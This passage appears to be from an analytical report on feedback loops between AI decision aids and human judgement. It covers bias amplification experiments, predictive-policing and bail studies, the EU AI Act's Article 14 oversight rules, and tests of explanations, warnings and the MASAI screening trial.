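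A second task, which separated bias from inaccuracy, asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, and again gave their own estimate first. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. When people worked with it, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they had worked alone. Another algorithm was equally inaccurate, but its errors went in both directions, and it produced no detectable bias. While people worked with the third, which was always right, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A good model can therefore improve people's judgement in the same way that a biased one distorts it. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally.

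The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 percent showed white men, although men of any race make up only 44 percent of financial managers in the United States. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at the generated pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time, and chose again. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32 to 38 percent. It did not rise significantly in a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns. The experiment measured only guesses about strangers in photographs, right after participants saw the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these effects last.

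### What happens if the loop continues

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", but their experiment stopped after one turn. Nobody retrained the network on the answers of the people it had influenced. A simple invented model shows what further turns could do:

new human bias = (1 − a) × b0 + a × g × (current human bias)

Here b0 is the bias people have on their own, a is the weight they give the machine, and g is the factor by which the machine multiplies the bias in its training data. In the faces experiment, b0 was 3 points and g was about 5.

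If people give the machine a weight of 0.1, their bias rises from 3 points to 4.2, then to 4.8 and 5.1, and settles at 5.4, nearly double the original error. If the weight is 0.2, every turn adds 2.4 points. The growth stops only because the machine's bias cannot exceed 50 points, the level at which it calls every array sad. The machine reaches that limit once people's bias passes 10 points, and people's bias then stays at 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 50 = 12.4 points.

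If a × g is less than 1, the bias would settle even without such a limit. But when a × g is just below 1, the bias settles at a high level, and a modest reduction in either number can lower that level a lot. Training the machine on more consistent answers lowers g, and relying on it less lowers a.

The experiments suggest very different values for both the weight people give the machine's bias and the factor by which the network multiplies bias. Participants' judgements of faces moved by about 6 points when the machine's bias was 15, a weight of roughly 0.4. Judgements of dots moved by 2 points when the machine's bias was 25, a weight of about 0.08. The network multiplied the bias by 1 when the answers were otherwise correct and by almost 17 when they were random. These figures can't be used to predict in general whether bias will keep growing in a loop.

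The model also keeps a and g fixed, though people who all follow the same machine may answer more consistently, which would lower g. It leaves out practice, which removed the participants' initial bias when they worked alone, and outcomes that might show people they were wrong. It assumes that everyone gives the machine the same weight and that all the new training data come from people who have used it.

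Taori and Hashimoto drop the last of these assumptions. In their mathematical model, each round adds *m* labels from people who have not used the machine and *k* labels from the machine itself. Suppose a newly trained model is never more biased than its training data by more than δ. They prove that the total increase in bias then never exceeds

((m + k) / m) × δ

If half the new labels come from people, the limit is 2δ, and if a tenth do, it is 10δ. A steady supply of independent human judgement therefore keeps the loop stable, however long it runs. But this guarantee holds only if the machine has not influenced those people. In a hospital where every doctor sees the model's output before deciding, the independent share *m* may be close to zero even though doctors enter every label by hand.

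### When decisions determine the data

Even people who judge every case correctly can give a model misleading data if earlier decisions determine which cases they see. Predictive policing is the standard example. Police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used PredPol, a program that uses records of past crimes to predict where crime will happen. Some of those records come from residents' reports, but others come from officers on patrol, who can only discover crime where they go.

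Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated using PredPol to predict drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared police records with an estimate of where people used drugs, based on public health data. The simulated program kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from estimated drug use. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), these neighbourhoods were predominantly Black.

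*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses the same data to explain why this happens. The neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents had 609, while a randomly chosen one had 7. Yet estimated drug use in the second was almost two-thirds of that in the first. A program that starts from such records makes predictions that reflect earlier decisions about where to look for drugs.

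They model the process as an urn with a red ball for each recorded incident in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The police should then divide their time equally, but their long-run division depends only on the starting balls and on chance. If they start with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the incident counts for the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most incidents, they will probably keep sending about 62 percent of patrols to area A. More patrols in A produce more records there, which seem to confirm that the patrols belong in A.

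If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that the police in this model will eventually send every patrol to the area with the higher rate. Suppose officers discover a crime on 10 percent of visits to area A and 11 percent of visits to area B. Each visit to B is a little more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes another visit to B more likely.

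That holds only if patrols are the sole source of data. Residents also report crime, whether or not an officer is nearby. If their reports and the crimes found by patrols have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area B about 53.6 percent of patrols in the same example. Area B has 52.4 percent of the crime, so the reports remove nearly all of the distortion. This assumes that residents report crime equally readily everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues think unlikely. In their simulations of PredPol, predictions still drifted when the data included many reports.

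They also propose a correction. If police spend 90 percent of their time in area A and 10 percent in area B, the program should discard 90 percent of the incidents they discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. Suppose that crime is equally common in both areas and that 100 days of patrols uncover 45 incidents in A and 5 in B. After the correction, an average of 4.5 remain from each. With this correction, predictions in simulations settled around the true rates. But it can't help with a crime that officers in one area ignore and officers in another record.

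The officers in this model always go where the program sends them. Real officers could patrol elsewhere, and what they found there might correct the records. But this would make little difference if they chose places they suspected for the same reasons that led the program to select them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Employers have the same selective labels problem as the courts in Dane County, because they see how well someone works only if they hire her. An employer who stops hiring from one college after a few poor appointments will never find out whether those employees were typical. A model trained on the employer's records will lack the same evidence, and if it recommends against the next applicant from that college, the employer will be less likely to get that evidence.

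A model trained on such records can learn the opposite of the prejudice behind them instead of copying it. In an invented example, two groups of defendants are equally dangerous. In each group, half the defendants each have a 10 percent chance of reoffending and the other half each have a 40 percent chance. The judge can tell which half a defendant belongs to by how they behave at the hearing, but the court doesn't record that behavior. She releases everyone in the first group but only the safer half of the second.

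In the court's records, 25 percent of the people she released from the first group reoffended, compared with 10 percent from the second. A model trained on these records will rate the second group as safer, so the judge's harshness towards that group biases the model in its favour. If police then watched the second group more closely and recorded more of its offences, the bias could turn against it again. The direction of the error depends on both how people selected the cases and how they recorded the outcomes.

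Online recommendations have the same gap, because users can rate only what a system shows them. In *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020) simulated a filter that showed users the items it expected them to like and learned from their responses. The filter wrongly predicted that users would not want 4 percent of the relevant items in one simulation and 75 percent in another that used real ratings, so it risked hiding those items. The danger therefore depends on the data. The simulated users also couldn't look for the missing items elsewhere, as real users might.

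### Five ways for a decision to feed back

Retraining is only one way a decision can feed back into a model. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five kinds of loop by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
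| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A borrower's credit score rises after she repays a loan |
| Model | The data used to train or test the model | A hiring model learns only about people the company hired |
| Outcome | The event the model is trying to predict | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

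How to stop a loop depends on which kind it is. An Allegheny family whose record grows with every investigation is in a feature loop, which would continue even if the county never retrained its model. In the interest-rate example, the lender might conclude from the default that the prediction was right. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the lender would also need to know what happened to similar borrowers with lower rates.

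Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can also reduce bias, and their credit example suggests how. If a score understates how reliable a woman is, but a lender gives her a loan anyway, her repayments will raise the score and correct the error. If the lender follows the score and refuses, she has no chance to prove it wrong. A human override can therefore help future applicants as well as the current one, because it adds an outcome that the model's data would otherwise lack.

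### Prejudice at the point of use

People who use a model may treat two groups differently even if the model treats both identically. This can happen through selective adherence, which means following a recommendation more readily when it agrees with a stereotype or belief one already holds. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term in a study of algorithmic advice in the public sector.

Suppose a risk tool wrongly gives high scores to 10 harmless families in each of two groups. A caseworker catches 8 of these mistakes in the first group, because high scores surprise her there, but only 2 in the second, where she expects them. She then investigates 2 harmless families in the first group and 8 in the second. An audit of the tool alone would miss this disparity, because the tool made the same number of mistakes in both groups. If developers later retrained the tool to predict her decisions,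 it would learn to treat the second group as riskier.

Researchers could test for selective adherence by showing people the same case and the same advice, and randomly changing only the group the person in the case belongs to. Selective adherence is much harder to identify from ordinary records, as Kentucky's bail reform shows. In the 2024 draft of the Kentucky study, Albright examined whether Black and white defendants benefited equally from the recommendation to release people with low or moderate scores.

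After the law recommended lenient bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, the share of white defendants with those scores who got it rose by 17.5 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, while the share of Black defendants rose by 9.4 points. White and Black defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards the white defendants were 10 points more likely to get it. Among high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, there was no consistent racial gap before or after the reform.

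Black defendants had higher scores on average, so there would have been some gap even if judges had followed every recommendation. Albright calculates that this gap would have been 3.3 points across all defendants. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from judges' discretion.

Most of this racial difference, which looks like selective adherence, arose between judges rather than within any one judge's decisions. Fewer than 5 percent of defendants were Black in more than half of Kentucky's counties, while more than 30 percent were in a handful of others. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright accounted for each judge responding differently to the reform, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

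A recommendation can increase leniency more for white defendants than for Black defendants even when no judge treats the races differently. In an invented example, one judge sees 95 white defendants and 5 Black ones, and the recommendation makes her 20 points more lenient towards all of them. Another judge sees 60 white defendants and 40 Black ones, and becomes 5 points more lenient towards all of them. Across both courts, leniency rises on average by about 14 points for white defendants and about 7 points for Black defendants.

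The null result within judges doesn't rule out that some Kentucky judges applied the recommendation unequally. The remaining difference was about 2 points, and judges with few Black defendants provide little information about it. The study also doesn't establish why judges in more diverse counties responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give them less political cover there, but the study doesn't measure this directly. The racial analysis deserves more caution than the main result because the main text of Albright's 2025 version no longer includes it.

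Judges may also respond to a score differently depending on a defendant's wealth, as in the simulated sentencing study that Green and Chen describe. Albright notes that Stevenson and Doleac's work in Virginia had a similar result to the Kentucky one, with judges more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

These differences could eventually affect the scores. People who have to post money are more likely to stay in jail before trial, and research that Albright cites found that detention affects the chance of a conviction. Kentucky's risk score counts earlier convictions, so a Black defendant whose judge ignored the recommendation could have a higher score at his next arrest than a white defendant who started with the same score. Detention can also keep a score lower, because the score counts missed court dates and a person in jail can't miss one.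 Albright did not follow defendants from one arrest to the next, so it is unknown which effect was larger.

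## What makes a human check on a recommendation effective?

In Kentucky, most of the racial gap in lenient bail came from judges' discretion rather than from the recommendations. But lawmakers who require a human decision-maker usually hope the person will catch the tool's mistakes and correct its biases. The European Union has written this hope into its law on artificial intelligence.

### What Article 14 requires

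The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, welfare, policing and the courts. The current rule on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stop the system and to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such output.

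Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls the tendency to over-rely on an AI system's output automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming it. One difficulty is that a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire alert wrote afterwards that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire.

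The right to override a recommendation doesn't guarantee an effective check either. Polish clerks almost never used theirs, apparently in part because they lacked time and feared their supervisors. A software company can't fix those problems through design, but a separate article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give the people who oversee them training, authority and support.

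The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum authorities. Separate checks are probably more effective than joint ones, since pairs in Skitka's flight simulator made about as many errors as people flying alone.

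None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in welfare or hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so a private employer could keep using an old hiring tool without ever meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

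The same amendment weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, doubts that people can do what rules requiring human oversight assume they can. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he reviewed 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as the EU's data protection law does. Others emphasise officials' discretion to override the tool, or require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

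Green argues that a ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get around, because an agency can have a clerk approve every result. Giving the clerk real discretion may not help, since people often reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct about three times as often as they actually were. Under policies that require meaningful oversight, people must understand the tool and weigh its advice against other factors, but Green finds little evidence that training or explanations enable them to do so.

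This leads to his second objection, that requiring human oversight can make a faulty tool acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court had concerns about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. But it let courts use COMPAS in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. If judges can't correct the tool's errors, their discretion reassures the public without protecting defendants. It also shifts blame from the officials who bought the tool to the people who use it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Green adds that if a tool needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

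The evidence is more mixed than this argument suggests. In one of Campagner and colleagues' studies, endoscopists were right far more often than wrong when they overrode their tool. Allegheny's screeners resisted many mistaken scores, which Green acknowledges as an exception. Some of the overrides that Green counts as harmful are open to dispute, since Virginia's judges departed from recommendations partly to be lenient towards young people. In Dane County, always following the risk assessment would have led to more needless cash bail.

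Defenders of Article 14 could also point out that it treats oversight as an addition to a good tool rather than a substitute for one. Oversight is particularly for risks that persist after a system has met the Act's other requirements. The provision as written answers Green's objection, but an agency might still take the presence of an overseer as a reason to worry less about those requirements.

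Green would keep people involved in decisions. He proposes that before an agency uses a tool in a high-stakes decision, it publish its reasons and evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could adopt the tool only after public review and approval, so reviewers could reject a useless tool before it harms anyone. But they can't know when a caseworker's file on one person contains another person's criminal record. Somebody still has to check individual cases, and the agency needs to know which kind of check works.

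Overseers may also recognise a problem and choose not to correct it. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a European Commission study in which overseers gave correct oversight only about half the time, mainly because they were trying to follow their organisation's goals rather than principles for responsible AI. Better information about the tool would do little to change the decision of a recruiter who sees that a recommendation is unfair but thinks her employer wants her to follow it.

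### Explanations

Many guidelines recommend that a system explain its advice, for example by highlighting the words in a document that most influenced it. A person who sees a bad reason should then be able to reject the advice.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as people were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. People did better with the AI than without it, but the explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

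An explanation can make a person more accurate without making her better at spotting a tool's errors. Suppose she and the tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the tool is right in 60 of them. If she accepts its advice half the time, regardless of who is right, she correctly accepts it in 30 cases and correctly rejects it in 20, so she gets 50 right. If an explanation persuades her to accept the advice 70 percent of the time, again regardless of who is right, she gets 42 + 12 = 54 right. If the tool were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, the same explanation would lower her score from 50 to 46.

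Other studies also give little reason to think that explanations help people check a model's recommendations. Green cites experiments in which explanations unrelated to how a model worked made people trust it more, and one in which seeing a model's inner workings made people worse at correcting its errors. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments, explanations made no significant difference on average.

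Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In some conditions the AI showed its recommended path, so participants could follow the line and see whether it went through a wall. Showing the path made people less likely to rely on wrong advice when the maze was hard, because following a line takes much less effort than solving the maze, but it made little difference when the maze was easy. Explanations that were hard to check helped less. A larger bonus for correct answers also made people rely less on wrong advice.

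In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the explanations didn't make the model's answers quicker to check. Someone who sees that the word "bitter" influenced a model still has to read the whole beer review to find out whether the writer liked the beer. The box that a colonoscopy aid draws around a polyp does make checking quicker, because the doctor can look straight at the marked spot. But the box doesn't help the doctor find polyps that the aid has missed.

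People can also check a route through a maze against walls they can see, but most official decisions offer nothing comparable. If a risk tool attributes a high score to an old conviction, a judge can confirm that the conviction exists, which could help her catch a wrong record, but she can't tell whether the model gave the conviction the right weight. Links to sources have a similar limit. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, apparent support from a source made the model's errors harder to reject.

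### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to make people check a recommendation is to require a step or a delay before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such designs cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal while keeping its flavour. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested which ingredient to replace and what to use instead. One design made participants decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

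People who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least encouragement to think.

The participants' dislike matters because it could lead a company to drop the design. A company that sells decision aids will hear complaints about the delay but may never hear about the errors it prevented. The delay also takes up working time, since a clerk who approves 300 recommendations a day and waits 30 seconds for each would spend two and a half hours waiting.

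Showing advice only on request takes less effort than requiring people to record their own answer first, but it may not slow them down when asking is easy. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, for instance, participants requested the chatbot's answer to most of the film questions. A requirement to answer first is harder to avoid, although a hurried clerk can enter anything and then copy the recommendation.

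Answering before seeing the advice can also make people stubborn, which may be why the doctors in four of Campagner and colleagues' seven studies rejected so much good advice. None of the seven studies shows what the same doctors would have done if they had seen the advice first. But if a tool is much more accurate than its users, even a modest increase in their resistance to it could cause more errors than it prevents.

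Recording officials' answers before they see the recommendation also shows what they would have decided alone, which ordinary records don't. This is useful whether or not answering first improves accuracy. An agency that keeps both the first and final answers can count how often its staff gave up a correct judgement and how often they rejected correct advice, at least in cases where it later learns the right answer.

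### Warnings

Adding a sentence of warning takes almost no effort compared with redesigning the procedure. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning stops people from picking up a machine's errors. They reused the invented disease from their 2023 experiments. As before, the supposed AI mislabelled every sample of one type, and they removed it partway through.

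The first experiment divided 175 students into three groups. One read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80 percent were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy. Both figures imply a 20 percent error rate, slightly above the true rate of 16.7 percent. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

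| Experiment and group | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20 percent wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80 percent correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In every comparison, people who had read a warning about the AI's errors made fewer of those errors than people who hadn't, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In the first experiment, the two groups differed significantly only in the second half of the phase with the AI, and not after the AI was removed. In the second, they differed significantly overall. In the third, which repeated the second, they did not differ significantly in either phase.

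The warning probably protected people's later judgements to some extent, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. In all three experiments, people who had been warned made 9 to 14 percentage points fewer errors after the AI was removed than people who had not. Vicente and Matute base their conclusion that the warning worked on a different comparison. In the third experiment, once the AI was gone, only people without the warning made significantly more errors than those who had never had the AI. This can't establish that the warning worked, because one difference can be significant and another not even when the two are close in size.

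The warnings did not make people reject correct labels in these experiments. But the task was very easy, and people who doubted a correct label could see for themselves that it was right. When people can't check advice this way, a warning might make them reject good advice too. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model after reading a warning that it might be biased.

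It isn't clear why a warning would help, since it apparently didn't give people a more accurate picture of the AI. Students who read nothing about its accuracy estimated that 22 percent of its labels were wrong, which was closer to the truth than the other two groups' estimates, yet they followed its errors the most. A person can know roughly how often a tool fails without knowing when. A more useful warning might be that the AI tends to be wrong when the colours are nearly balanced, but nobody in these experiments received that warning. A developer has to find such a pattern before warning people about it, and could often correct the model at that point instead.

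The warnings also did not stop people from extending the error. In the first two experiments, people classified evenly mixed samples in the direction of the AI's bias about equally often whether or not they had been warned. In the third, both groups that had used the AI did so more than the group that had not used it.

Warnings also made no difference to people who wrote with a biased writing assistant. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which participants followed incorrect advice even after reading about the AI's limitations. In the invented disease experiment, participants could check the label against a clear rule they had practised beforehand, whereas a person forming an opinion about the death penalty has no such rule.

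### Withholding advice

A warning leaves bad advice on the screen and relies on people to reject it. An organisation could instead hide recommendations that are likely to make decisions worse. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a decision-maker who fears blame supports this for some hard cases. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the AI's mid-range predictions made radiologists less accurate, so a hospital could, for example, show only predictions close to zero.

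In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained an algorithm to give advice only when the advice was likely to improve a person's own assessment. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this selective advice than with advice that followed a fixed rule. The algorithm used each person's own assessment as input, so people had to make one before they received help.

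People can also learn from a missing recommendation. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have an abnormality, and the tool shows its prediction only when it is close to zero. It shows a prediction for 60 patients, one of whom has the abnormality. Of the other 40, 9 have it, or 22.5 percent. A radiologist who knows the rule can infer from a missing prediction that the patient's risk is more than twice the average. If she adds this to a suspicion based on the same X-ray, she may count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did when they saw the prediction.

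To decide which recommendations to hide, an organisation needs to know how well people decide with and without them in similar cases. That requires a trial, or at least a period when the tool runs without staff seeing its recommendations, and the results may change as the staff or the tool improves. Hiding a score could also be hard to defend. If a child comes to harm after the agency kept a high score from the caseworker, few people will accept the explanation that showing such scores usually makes decisions worse.

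### When the score decides how many people look

These remedies all try to change how a person responds to advice about a case. The MASAI trial in Swedish breast screening instead used an AI system's risk score to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which the AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

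Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's workload and the number of cancers found in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues reported its main outcome, the number of interval cancers, in *The Lancet* in 2026. Interval cancers are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Radiologists missed some of them at the screening, and others grew afterwards.

| | With the AI score | Two radiologists, no AI |
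|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The new procedure found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, the reduction that Sánchez reports. The more important result for human oversight is the rate of interval cancers, which are discovered between screenings. If radiologists had relaxed too much when they saw a low score, with no colleague to read the image after them, they should have missed more cancers, and this rate should have risen. It was instead 12 percent lower. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. But the trial was designed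 to test whether the rate was no more than 20 percent higher under the new procedure, and the result met that standard.

Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some would probably have been found later at a more dangerous stage, but others might never have caused harm, and treating them would have been unnecessary. The AI group had fewer aggressive cancers between screenings (43 compared with 59), which suggests that at least some of the earlier detection was valuable.

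The trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the readings and how much from the marks on the images. It also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists were fairly experienced. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions, so a clinic staffed mainly by junior doctors might not get the same result.

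MASAI still meets Green's demand better than most uses of AI, because it tested the tool, the staff and the rule together before other hospitals adopted the procedure. The conditions were unusually favourable for such a test, because cancers that radiologists miss usually become apparent later, whether or not the AI flagged them. By contrast, a welfare office may never learn that it wrongly refused someone help.

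### Accuracy now, beliefs and skill later

Nearly all of these tests measured decisions people made while they had the tool or minutes after it was removed. A remedy that improves those decisions may not improve people's later beliefs or their ability to decide without the tool, and it may make them worse.

| Remedy | Decisions with the tool | Later beliefs | Later unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|
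| Explanations | Better if they make errors easy to see | Not tested | Not tested |
| Deciding first | Less wrong advice followed, but good advice may lose out too | Can still drift towards the tool's bias | Keeps people practising |
| Warnings | Mixed results | Some protection likely, for minutes | Not tested |
| Withholding advice | Better if the organisation hides the right cases | Less exposure to the tool's errors | Keeps people practising on some cases |
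| Readers assigned by score | More cancers found with less work | Not tested | Less practice |

Deciding before seeing a recommendation can protect people's skill, but Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces suggests that it doesn't protect their beliefs. Participants' first answers drifted towards the network's bias even though they gave them before seeing its answer. The same sequence helps learners when the tool is right, as it may have helped Go players. If a hospital's tool is biased, doctors who decide first could therefore keep the habit of searching for themselves but learn to search for the wrong thing.

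Warnings and deciding before seeing the advice both make people less willing to follow it. This helps only while the advice is often wrong in ways they can detect. As a tool improves, the same resistance leads them to reject more good advice than bad. An organisation that cares only about current accuracy would then relax the check or let the tool decide alone. If it also wants staff who can take over when the tool fails, it has to accept some avoidable errors.

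The conflict between reducing workload and maintaining skill is greatest in the Swedish procedure, where radiologists do a little over half as many readings as before. This may not matter for an experienced doctor, but a trainee gets fewer images to learn from and fewer chances to compare her reading with a colleague's. MASAI did not test how well the radiologists read mammograms without the AI afterwards.

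One compromise is to leave a small random share of cases outside the new procedure. Staff would keep practising, the organisation could measure how they do without the tool, and developers would get some decisions made without its advice. Based on the MASAI figures, if a programme screening 100,000 women sent 5 percent of them through the old procedure, radiologists would do roughly 4,600 more readings and find about seven fewer cancers at screening. The women in that 5 percent would face a higher risk of a missed cancer so that radiologists could maintain a skill that mainly protects other patients, so a hospital would need a good reason to think it will one day need that skill.
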